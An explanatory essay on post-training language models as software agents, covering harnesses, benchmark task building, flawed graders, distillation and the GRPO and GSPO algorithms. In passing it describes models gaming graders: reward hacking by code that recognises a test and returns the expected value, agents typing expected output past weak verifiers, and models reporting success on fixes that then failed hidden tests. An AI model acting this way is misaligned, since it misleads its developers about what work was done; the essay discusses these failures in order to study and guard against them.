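# Post-training language models to act as agents: fundamental advance or refinement of existing methods?

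## Models, harnesses and the question of what has changed

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. For the first few years of public use, people mostly typed a question and read the reply. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly also trained models to work as agents. An agent works through a task, such as fixing a bug in a piece of software, over many steps, opening files, running commands and reading the results while the person does something else. This training is part of post-training, which covers all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus.

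*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes a "paradigm shift" from models that generate single replies to models that make decisions in a changing environment. A more modest reading is that developers took the reinforcement learning they already used on mathematics problems and applied it to longer tasks with tools. The two readings differ mainly over which facts matter, so it is necessary to explain first how the training works.

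### What the model produces and what the harness does

A model takes in tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words, and outputs only tokens. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software turns the user's request into a prompt, the prompt is converted into tokens, and the model produces new tokens that are converted back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

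A second program, the harness (many papers call it a scaffold), therefore opens files and runs tests. The harness puts a list of tools into the prompt, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Instead of replying, the model can output a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for instance the tool "shell" with a command that prints the file README.md. The harness recognises this tool call, runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again with the whole text. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the turn.

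The model keeps no memory between these queries, so its only information about the job so far is in that growing text. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one query's input and output combined, which limits how long the text can grow. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the window. Codex handles this through context compaction, replacing the earlier part of the run with a shorter summary once the text passes a certain length, so that the run can continue.

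Definitions of a harness differ slightly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness by one function, which is to supply the context the task needs at each step and nothing misleading. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) probably has the most practical definition, which includes what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results return to it and when execution may stop. Here, a harness is the program around a model that supplies its prompts and tools, manages its context, runs its actions and decides when it stops. An agent is the model and the harness together, so an agent's score reflects both.

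### One bug fix, from issue to submission

In January 2025, Anthropic published an engineering post describing a typical run on a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked for solvability. No model had yet solved half of them. Each problem starts from a real complaint, or "issue", that someone filed against an open-source Python project, and the model gets a working copy of the project's code from just before its developers fixed the fault. Anthropic's harness was small, with a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

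The model's first tool call requested the structure of the repository (the project's folder of code), and the harness returned it. The model then wrote a short script, following the steps in the issue, that should trigger the fault. It ran the script, and the fault appeared. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to see whether the fault had gone. After 12 steps the model submitted its work and the harness stopped. Other tasks took more than a hundred turns, and in some the model continued until it ran out of context.

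Even this minimal harness helped the model avoid and recover from mistakes. The editing tool replaced a passage only if it occurred exactly once in the file; otherwise the model got an error message and could retry. The tool also required full file paths, because models had made mistakes with relative ones after moving to another folder. A harness without these checks would have turned some of those mistakes into failures, lowering the score with no change in the model.

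After the model submitted its fix, a separate program ran the unit tests (small automatic checks) that the project's developers had attached to their own fix. The model never saw these hidden tests. Anthropic found that the model often reported success on work that then failed them. In some cases the model had patched a symptom where the code needed a deeper change. In others the fix was reasonable but did not match what the tests expected, so hidden tests are a good but imperfect measure of a repair.

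### How training changes the model

Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the resulting model as a "base model" with a broad range of information. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that information, mostly in two ways.

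In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For an agent, the examples are usually records of successful attempts at a task. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results is called a trajectory. Training on trajectories from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. Distillation takes little compute, but it cannot by itself improve the best models because it needs an existing model as a teacher.

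Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The adjustment depends on each attempt's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the average of the attempts it is compared with. The attempts take place in an environment, which might be a repository inside a sealed-off virtual machine, together with its grader. When the grader is a program, as with the unit tests above, the score is called a verifiable reward. Such programs can be fooled. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected value.

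Papers in this area often report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) reports both measures on SWE-bench Verified for an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, before and after training on software repairs. Pass@1 rose from 11% to 39%, and pass@10 from 31% to 58%. The trained model solved more tasks in one attempt than the untrained model solved in ten. However, the untrained model's main problem was badly formatted commands, so some of the gain came from learning the correct format rather than from a new ability.

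### The older pipeline, 2022 to early 2025

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that current pipelines still combine all the historical stages described here.

Learning from human preferences came first, in the form that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. People wrote example replies, and the model learned to imitate them. People then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model, using a 2017 algorithm called PPO, as *LoongSage* (2026), a paper on training software, recounts. Each training episode consisted of only one prompt, one reply and one score. This training made models helpful and polite but was less effective at making them correct, since a reward model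 only estimates what people like.

Mathematics and short programs avoid that problem because a program can compare an answer with the known solution, or run code against its tests, without anyone having to guess at taste. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm GRPO for mathematical reasoning in 2024. OpenAI's o1, released in September of that year, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, then showed that rewarding correct outcomes could lead models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these models, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training. The episodes were still closed, however, because nothing outside the model responded until it had given its answer, even if it produced thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

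Researchers had been getting models to call tools by prompting and fine-tuning from 2023 onwards, according to *LoongSage*. Reinforcement learning was later extended to the whole sequence of steps and tool calls in a task. Software repair shows the change well because researchers have trained models to do it both in one pass and over many steps. SWE-RL, a 2025 system, had the model write a complete patch in one pass, with no chance to run anything, according to Golubev and colleagues. Their own model worked inside the repository for dozens of steps, with a context of up to 131,000 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if it did not, less a penalty for runs that went on too long. Learning is harder in this second case because a single final score applies to every decision in the run, good or bad.

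### Four tests

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "fundamental advance." Four questions distinguish these meanings.

Agent training poses a different problem from preference training, but it does not appear to need a new learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues argue for a paradigm shift by formalizing the difference between the two problems. Preference training is a decision problem with one step, in which the model sees the whole situation. Agent training has many steps, the model gets only partial observations, and its actions change what happens next. Yet the algorithms their survey describes serve both kinds of training, and the oldest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Golubev and colleagues likewise used a published variant of GRPO, changing its length penalty to count steps instead of tokens. "Method" could fairly include the environments and the engineering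 that keeps long runs stable, and in that wider sense, whether agent training needs a new method is a much more open question.

Another question is whether training produces success on tasks where the starting model fails however often it tries. If so, the model has gained an ability, whereas raising pass@1 towards a pass@k that was already high only makes an existing ability reliable. There is reason to suspect the latter, because when every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts have the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents as strongly dependent on what the base model can already find, which is why many developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. However, skills learned on easier tasks may enable the model to succeed at some harder ones, which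 it can then learn from too. Experiments also cannot establish that a model would fail however often it tried, because they stop at some finite k, and even ten attempts is a small number.

A model that has practised for thousands of rollouts in one harness may have learned to repair software in general, or only with that harness's tools. In its documentation, Anthropic describes the formats of certain tools as "trained-in" and says that its model, Claude, calls them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing. OpenAI warns that its open model gpt-oss will not work correctly outside the message format it was built for. Both statements are advice to customers and include no measurements, so they establish that models depend on the harness but not by how much. Measuring that dependence requires a held-out harness, which researchers use for testing and never for training.

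The remaining question is how far the gains from training extend to tasks, harnesses or domains outside the training data, which researchers call transfer. Programming is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because software comes with tests, which most office work lacks. If practice on code also makes a model better at, say, gathering evidence for a report, then the training has taught it something general about carrying out long tasks.

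These questions call for different evidence. Swapping harnesses around an unchanged model shows what the harness contributes, but not what training contributes. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of training, but usually on an open model some way behind the best. For the leading models, outsiders must rely mostly on the developers' documentation and the finished product's behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* criticises how little developers disclose about how they build them.

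### Small changes in method, large changes in use

Even if the training methods are not fundamentally new, their practical effect can be very large. If a task takes fifty steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. The improvement at each step is only one of degree, but it turns a tool that nearly always fails into one that succeeds more often than not. Real agents are more forgiving than this example because they can notice an error and go back, which Anthropic saw its newer model do more often than older ones. Even so, modest gains in reliability at each step compound over long tasks.

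Usefulness also tends to have a threshold. An agent is worth little if checking its work takes as much effort as doing the job, but a somewhat more reliable agent is worth a lot. Progress in 2025 seems to fit this pattern. Karpathy, whom Willison also quotes, attributes most of it to much longer runs of reinforcement learning on models of similar size, that is, to more of the same kind of training. The blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, reports Willison's own judgement, from a talk at the PyCon US conference in 2026, that coding agents crossed a quality threshold in November 2025 and could then do real work. This is one experienced user's judgement of whole agents, and it does not separate improvements in the models from improvements in the harnesses around them.

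## Building tasks and teaching by example

Longer training needs more tasks. Each task for an agent includes working software, an instruction, and a program that can grade the result automatically. Developers of open models have published how they build such tasks, mostly in two formats.

### Two task formats

A repository task starts from a real software project. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes the version built at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The builder fixes the project at one commit, a saved state in its history, so every attempt begins from identical files. The builder puts the project and the other software it needs to run into a container, a sealed-off system that the developer can throw away afterwards. The agent then receives a change request, such as a bug report or a description of a new feature.

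Two groups of tests grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change, so they must fail on the original code and pass once the builder applies a reference solution. Pass-to-pass tests check existing behaviour and must pass both before and after. Without them, an agent could stop an error by deleting the feature that caused it and still pass. As in Anthropic's SWE-bench run, the agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests, and the grader runs both groups on the finished patch (the set of edits the agent made).

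In a terminal task, the agent works at a command line and has to leave the system in a certain state. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the four parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, the benchmark whose layout many builders copy: an instruction, a container, a set of checks and a reference solution. In an example from *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a terminal agent trained at Tencent, the instruction might ask the agent to search hundreds of commits for the one that introduced a defect, fix the defect and prove that the fix works. Afterwards, a program called a verifier inspects the state of the system. It may check that a file exists at the right path, has the correct format and contains numbers within a tolerance.

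The verifier usually doesn't check how the agent reached the result. This lets the format cover system administration, data processing and scientific computing as well as programming, but it also makes cheating easier, because an agent that types in the expected output produces the same file as one that computed it. To guard against this, a model in the *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) pipeline drafts a verifier, attacks it by playing a lazy student who submits an empty file or made-up data, and then strengthens it. *Endless Terminals* (2026) uses two simple checks. The final tests must fail in the starting state, and at least one of 16 attempts by a strong model must succeed. The second check removes impossible tasks, but it also removes possible ones that are too hard for that model.

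### Mined, generated and written tasks

The oldest source of repository tasks is the public record of how people fixed real software. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, searched 358 Python projects for pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review, and extracted 64,689 candidate tasks. Getting old code to run was the hard part, because each version needs the packages it used at the time. The team did this for 11 projects and produced 2,438 tasks, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 core-hours of computing. The containers take up 6 terabytes, and nearly a third of the tasks come from a single project, the data-analysis library pandas. Automation has not made this search much less wasteful. The pipeline in *SWE-Next* (2026) executed 102,582 candidates and kept 2,308, about 2%.

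*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drew more tasks from the same history by starting from ordinary commits, most of which have no written issue. It generated tests for commits that lacked them, then used a model to write the issue text from the code change and the failing tests. This produced 8,135 tasks. A model trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic issues solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 28.0% solved by a model trained on 400 trajectories from real issues.

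Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of work. They got one recent version of each of 128 projects running and then broke it in many ways. A model inserted a bug on request, rewrote a function from its description alone, or undid an old pull request, while a script made mechanical changes such as swapping an operator. A change became a task if it broke at least one test that had passed. This gave 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time, or roughly a second and a half of human work per task, against five minutes for SWE-Gym. (The money paid for issue texts for only 10,000 of the tasks. At the stated price, the rest would add about $1,000.)

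Some synthetic bugs are more useful for training than others. With equal numbers of training examples, a student model trained on bugs that a model had inserted on request solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified, while students trained on bugs from the other three methods solved 8.6% to 9.2%. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) attributes the limited variety of earlier synthetic bugs partly to what a general model already knows about making them, and proposes training a bug-making model on real fixes instead.

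Terminal tasks are now being generated in large numbers too. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) expanded 639 verified tasks into 37,484. Each round adds executable steps to the reference solution, then rewrites the verifier and the instruction to match. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes a similar pipeline that produced thousands of terminal tasks. In it, one agent builds each task and another revises it and removes shortcuts.

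Experts can also write tasks from scratch, as they did for the 1,700 that Mehta and colleagues used. Each specification lists requirements that a test can check one by one, including what must not change. A new task also has no solution in a public repository that a model may have seen during pretraining. Mehta and colleagues don't report the cost, but an earlier project suggests that even checking tasks takes a lot of expert labour. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates to produce the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

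### When the grader is wrong

The standard check on a repository task is to confirm that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. This shows that at least one correct solution passes, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both errors in SWE-Gym using models from two companies. They counted a test as too strict only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix that one of the models had written and run. By this standard, 55% of the tasks they judged had such a test, or 48% counting only the cases that both models confirmed. One test called a private method that the issue never named. In another task, adding one sentence to the issue raised a small model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Two of the researchers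 checked 45 suspect test conditions by hand and agreed that 33 were too strict, so the exact share is uncertain. It is clearer that many tasks that look hard are mislabelled. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had an overly strict test, against 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Weak tests are common too. About a quarter of the different patches that passed were wrong, including one for pandas that satisfied every test while ignoring one of the function's arguments. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked R2E-Gym and two other collections for weak tests by having a model write plausible but wrong patches. Such a patch passed every test on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks.

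Adding tests is the obvious remedy, but the new tests may simply check for the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that one project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified had to revise or remove additions on 53 of the 500 tasks for this reason. Expert review also misses flawed tests. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its engineers had approved but its o3 model did not solve consistently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that most of the frequently failed problems had tests that reject valid solutions.

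The instruction can also give too much away. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried putting the code of a hidden test into the issue text. The teacher model solved more tasks, but the student trained on its trajectories was less likely to try to reproduce the bug, which is a useful habit. It did so in only 127 of 500 test problems, against 379 for a student trained on ordinary issue texts. The two students' scores were close (7.3% against 7.7%, well within the margin of error), so the difference in behavior could not have been seen from the benchmark score alone. Tencent's audit rejects terminal tasks outright for leaked tests, hidden requirements or verifiers that are too weak. Its first full review accepted only 5,902 of 15,000 tasks.

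Cleaning the data helps, though perhaps less than one would expect from the error rates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained one model by reinforcement learning on audited tasks and another on an equal number of original tasks of matched difficulty. The first scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Their original set was already better than the raw collection, because they had limited never-solved tasks to 15%. Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable further difference in their experiments, but Liu and colleagues found a gain from stronger tests.

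### Keeping the attempts that pass

The supervised stage, which follows task building, is usually distillation with a filter added. A developer runs a teacher model on many tasks, discards the failed attempts and trains a student model on the rest. The student learns to produce the teacher's reasoning and tool calls, while the results of those calls serve only as context.

In *Polar*, an NVIDIA paper on a system for training models inside existing harnesses, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such collection. They ran the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 1,638 tasks from seven SWE-Gym projects, with up to an hour for each. They accepted a trajectory only if the final patch passed every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, which left 504 trajectories (30.8%), averaging 51 model turns. The collection took about 64 GPU-hours (eight hours on one eight-GPU machine), or less than eight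 GPU-minutes per accepted trajectory.

| Project | Attempts | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of attempts | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moto | 343 | 184 | 53.6% | 22% | 37% |
| mypy | 257 | 101 | 39.3% | 16% | 20% |
| conan | 71 | 27 | 38.0% | 4% | 5% |
| pydantic | 81 | 24 | 29.6% | 5% | 5% |
| dvc | 219 | 45 | 20.5% | 14% | 9% |
| pandas | 477 | 98 | 20.5% | 30% | 19% |
| dask | 141 | 25 | 17.7% | 9% | 5% |

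The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, which add up to 1,589 attempts, 49 short of the stated total. The paper also gives 19.7% for pandas, so the shares are approximate. The filter changed the mix of libraries considerably. Moto supplied about a fifth of the attempts but over a third of the training data, while pandas fell from 30% to 19%. A student trained on this set therefore gets mostly the kind of problem that was already easy for its teacher. Given the audit of SWE-Gym, these easy problems also include tasks whose issue text contains everything needed to pass the tests.

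Repeated attempts make the imbalance worse. If a teacher succeeds in eight of ten attempts at one task and one of ten at another, the data will contain eight examples of the first task for each example of the second. Pan and colleagues found that keeping at most two trajectories per task worked slightly better than keeping them all. Yang, Lieret and colleagues, whose teacher succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts, kept at most three. The filter probably favours short attempts as well, since *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that success rates fall steadily as the number of turns grows. A cap can't supply examples for tasks that the teacher never solves, but *FailForge* (2026) describes a method for turning repeated failures on those tasks into extra training material.

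How much this skew hurts is less clear. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained four student models, one for each of four levels of estimated difficulty, on 500 successful trajectories each. The scores showed no trend (12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, from easiest to hardest), so the problem may be repetition and narrow coverage more than easiness itself.

Passing the tests is also a crude standard for an example. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the student imitates every step, including any pointless searching or mistaken reasoning that came before a correct patch. One response is to grade the examples more finely, as *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) does by weighting each trajectory according to its outcome, exploration and length.

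Another approach is to stop filtering out failed trajectories. Pi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on generated terminal tasks. It scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when they kept every trajectory and 5.06% when they kept only the successful ones. They suggest that failed attempts show the model what errors look like and how to recover from them. However, the unfiltered set had 264,207 examples and the filtered one 83,448, and more data also helped in their other experiments. Without a comparison at equal size, the result is stronger evidence that discarding two-thirds of the data hurts than that failed attempts are valuable in themselves.

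### What examples teach and what they leave out

A few hundred examples can teach a model to operate a harness. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model repeated the same action three times in a row in 21.0% of its SWE-bench Verified attempts, down from 39.6%, and finished without making any edit in 33.8%, down from 45.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems, up from 7.0%. Students also learn good and bad work habits from the examples, as the student that stopped reproducing bugs shows. They seem to learn reasoning too, since Jain and colleagues got 34.4% when the examples included the teacher's written thoughts and 30.4% when they didn't.

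Imitation is weaker at teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes. The examples cover only situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an error the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation unlike any in its training data and is more likely to err again. Something like this happened to the student in the SWE-smith experiments, which solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. More than a quarter of its attempts contained at least ten similar commands in a row, often to page through a file. The rate was under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had supplied its examples. The student's attempts with such repetition failed 89% of the time. But the loops may be more a symptom than a cause of failure, because changes to the harness that broke them up did not seem to raise the score.

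Training the student on its own successes, an obvious fix, has had mixed results. Pan and colleagues added 868 successful trajectories from their trained 32-billion-parameter model to the original 491 and trained again from the same starting point. The score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 problems, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In a second harness that guides the model through fixed stages, two rounds of self-training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7% to 10%, but the 32-billion-parameter model only from 19.0% to 19.7%. Because this method discards failures, it gives the student no direct signal about which of its own actions to avoid. Reinforcement learning can provide that signal by lowering the probability of what the model did in its worse attempts.

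Some developers now skip supervised training and go straight to reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.7 Code, which already solved 60.1% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, had already post-trained it for coding, so it may already have had a supervised stage. There is no agreed threshold for how often a starting model must succeed before this approach works. Yang, Shi and colleagues started from a model that solved 43.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and still trained it on examples first, which raised the score to 49.4% before reinforcement learning took it to 64.0%. *Post-Training Large Language Models as Software Engineering Agents*, a University of Waterloo thesis, concludes from three case studies that the choice should depend on the task, including how easily a program can check the result.

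### How new the method is

The supervised stage most clearly continues earlier work when judged by the first test, whether the method is new. Researchers had already applied it to mathematics in 2023, under the name rejection sampling fine-tuning, or filtered behaviour cloning. The cap on easy problems also follows a finding from mathematical reasoning. Yang, Lieret and colleagues say their bug-making method extends a 2023 idea from single programs to whole repositories.

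The supply of tasks has changed much more. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith all report results for the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, trained with essentially the same kind of fine-tuning. The model started at about 7% on SWE-bench Verified and reached 20.6% with 491 trajectories, 34.4% with 3,321 and 40.2% with 5,016. The comparison is loose because the teachers and harnesses differed, but the fine-tuned score nearly doubled within five months without a change to the learning rule. If "method" includes the tools that turn a code repository into thousands of graded exercises, that part is fairly new.

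This record comes mainly from universities and from companies that publish their models. It shows that open models could make large gains without a new way of learning from examples, but the leading laboratories may use methods they have not described.

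## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning uses an agent's failures as well as its successes. Developers of open agents mostly do it with GRPO or a close relative.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a more efficient version of PPO. PPO needs a value model, a second network about as large as the language model, to estimate at every token how well the attempt is going. The value model takes a lot of memory and computing, and its estimates are hard to get right when the only reward comes after the last token. GRPO replaces the value model with the average score of several attempts at the same task.

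For a task *x*, the model produces a group of *G* rollouts, and the grader gives rollout *i* a reward *R*ᵢ. The advantage of that rollout is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose that two of eight rollouts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. With only one success in eight, the figures would be +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

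Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} J_i\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

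Here 𝔼 is an average over tasks and their rollouts, *J*ᵢ is the contribution of rollout *i*, *y*ᵢ is the text of that rollout, |*y*ᵢ| is its length in tokens, and *y*ᵢ,ₜ is its *t*-th token. The numerator, π_θ, is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that token, given the task and everything before it. The denominator, π_old, is the same probability under the version of the model that produced the rollout. The ratio *w* starts at 1 and rises as training makes the token more likely.

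Rollouts take a lot of compute, so developers usually produce a large batch, split it into portions and update the weights after each portion. The ratio is needed because, from the second update onwards, the model differs from the one that made the rollouts. The clip function limits how large that difference can become. With ε at 0.2, a token in a successful rollout that had an initial probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.60. In a failed rollout, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.40.

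The original objective also subtracted a penalty, called the KL term, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Mehta and colleagues leave it out. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open NVIDIA model, describes a simpler method. The researchers drop the penalty in almost every stage and update the weights only once per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and the clipping never takes effect. This reduces the method to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with rewards normalised within each group.

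### Why tool outputs stay out of the loss

A rollout on a mathematics problem usually contains only the model's own tokens, but an agent's rollout also contains the file listings, error messages and test results that the harness inserted. Developers mask these inserted tokens by leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises (here, the negative of the objective), so the sums above cover only tokens that the model wrote. Without the mask, training on a failed rollout in which the agent opened a file would make the model less likely to predict the file's real contents, even though the model only chose to open the file.

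*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, warns that a model trained on query results would also memorise the database. The masked tokens stay in the context because the model's later steps depend on them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in post-training, describes masking as the one new discipline of multi-step training. It recommends building the mask piece by piece as the rollout grows and having the program check it, since mistakes are easy to make and produce no error message.

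It is less clear that developers should also mask tool outputs in the supervised stage. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares models trained to predict only an agent's commands with models trained to predict the terminal's replies too. The models trained on both did better after GRPO and kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, such as file paths and options. Training on commands alone made models worse than the base model at predicting terminal output. Predicting what a command will do is a useful skill for an agent, and supervised training has no reward to distort it.

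### One ratio for the whole rollout

Long outputs can make GRPO unstable. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that some runs on very large models at Alibaba collapsed and could not be recovered, even by returning to an earlier copy of the weights. They attribute this to the ratio GRPO uses to reweight each token. Reweighting is a standard correction for data from an older model, but it relies on averaging over many samples, and a rollout supplies only one sample for each token position. The ratios therefore add noise, which accumulates as rollouts get longer.

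Their algorithm, GSPO, keeps the group-relative advantage but uses one ratio for each rollout:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

The fraction is the ratio of the complete rollout's probabilities under the two versions of the model, which equals the product of all the token ratios. The exponent turns this product into a geometric mean. If every token in a 50,000-token rollout became 0.02% more likely, the rollout would become about 22,000 times more likely, but *s* would be only 1.0002. Because *s* changes so little, the clipping range has to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues set it from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 below and 0.27 above for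 GRPO.

The change matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. These contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and activate only a few for each token. The Kimi model that Mehta and colleagues trained has a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) but uses 32 billion at a time. A small update can change which experts the model selects. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts active for the same rollout were different after a single update. Individual token probabilities and GRPO's ratios then change sharply, while the average over a rollout stays fairly steady. The team had previously recorded which experts were active and forced the model to reuse them, which took extra memory and communication, but GSPO made this unnecessary.

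Other researchers accept the result but doubt the explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type on mathematics with GSPO, then repeated the training with the clipping but without the reweighting. The learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO may therefore work better because it drops whole rollouts that have drifted too far, rather than because its weights are more correct. Its developers also tested it on mathematics and programming contests, so most of the evidence for its stability comes from single long replies. *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO treats the entire text as one unit, a limitation that matters more for agents. Zheng and colleagues had already proposed a variant that allows a different advantage for each token, and they suggested using it for multi-turn training.

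### Tasks that produce no signal

A group teaches the model nothing when all its rollouts get the same reward. If the model solves a task with probability *q* on each attempt, and the reward is simply pass or fail, this happens with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

which is the chance that all *G* attempts succeed plus the chance that all fail. Mehta and colleagues work this out for groups of eight. A task with a 10% pass rate gives no signal 43% of the time, and one with a 5% pass rate gives none 66% of the time. The same formula shows how much larger groups help:

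| Pass rate per attempt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The tasks a model could learn most from are therefore the ones most likely to waste computing. Eight rollouts near a limit of 256,000 tokens use about two million tokens. On a task with a 5% pass rate, all eight would fail about two-thirds of the time, giving the model nothing to learn from. Very easy tasks also waste computing, because every rollout succeeds. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company's coding model came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run.

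Yang, Liu and colleagues used large groups of rollouts for the agent stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2's training. Each batch contained 1,024 attempts at software repair, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The model used the OpenHands harness, with up to 256,000 tokens and 200 turns per attempt. The researchers had first tested an earlier version of the model 16 times on each task, then removed every task it always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved. Keeping some of the unsolved tasks makes sense, because a model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts but only a 27% chance of failing all 64.

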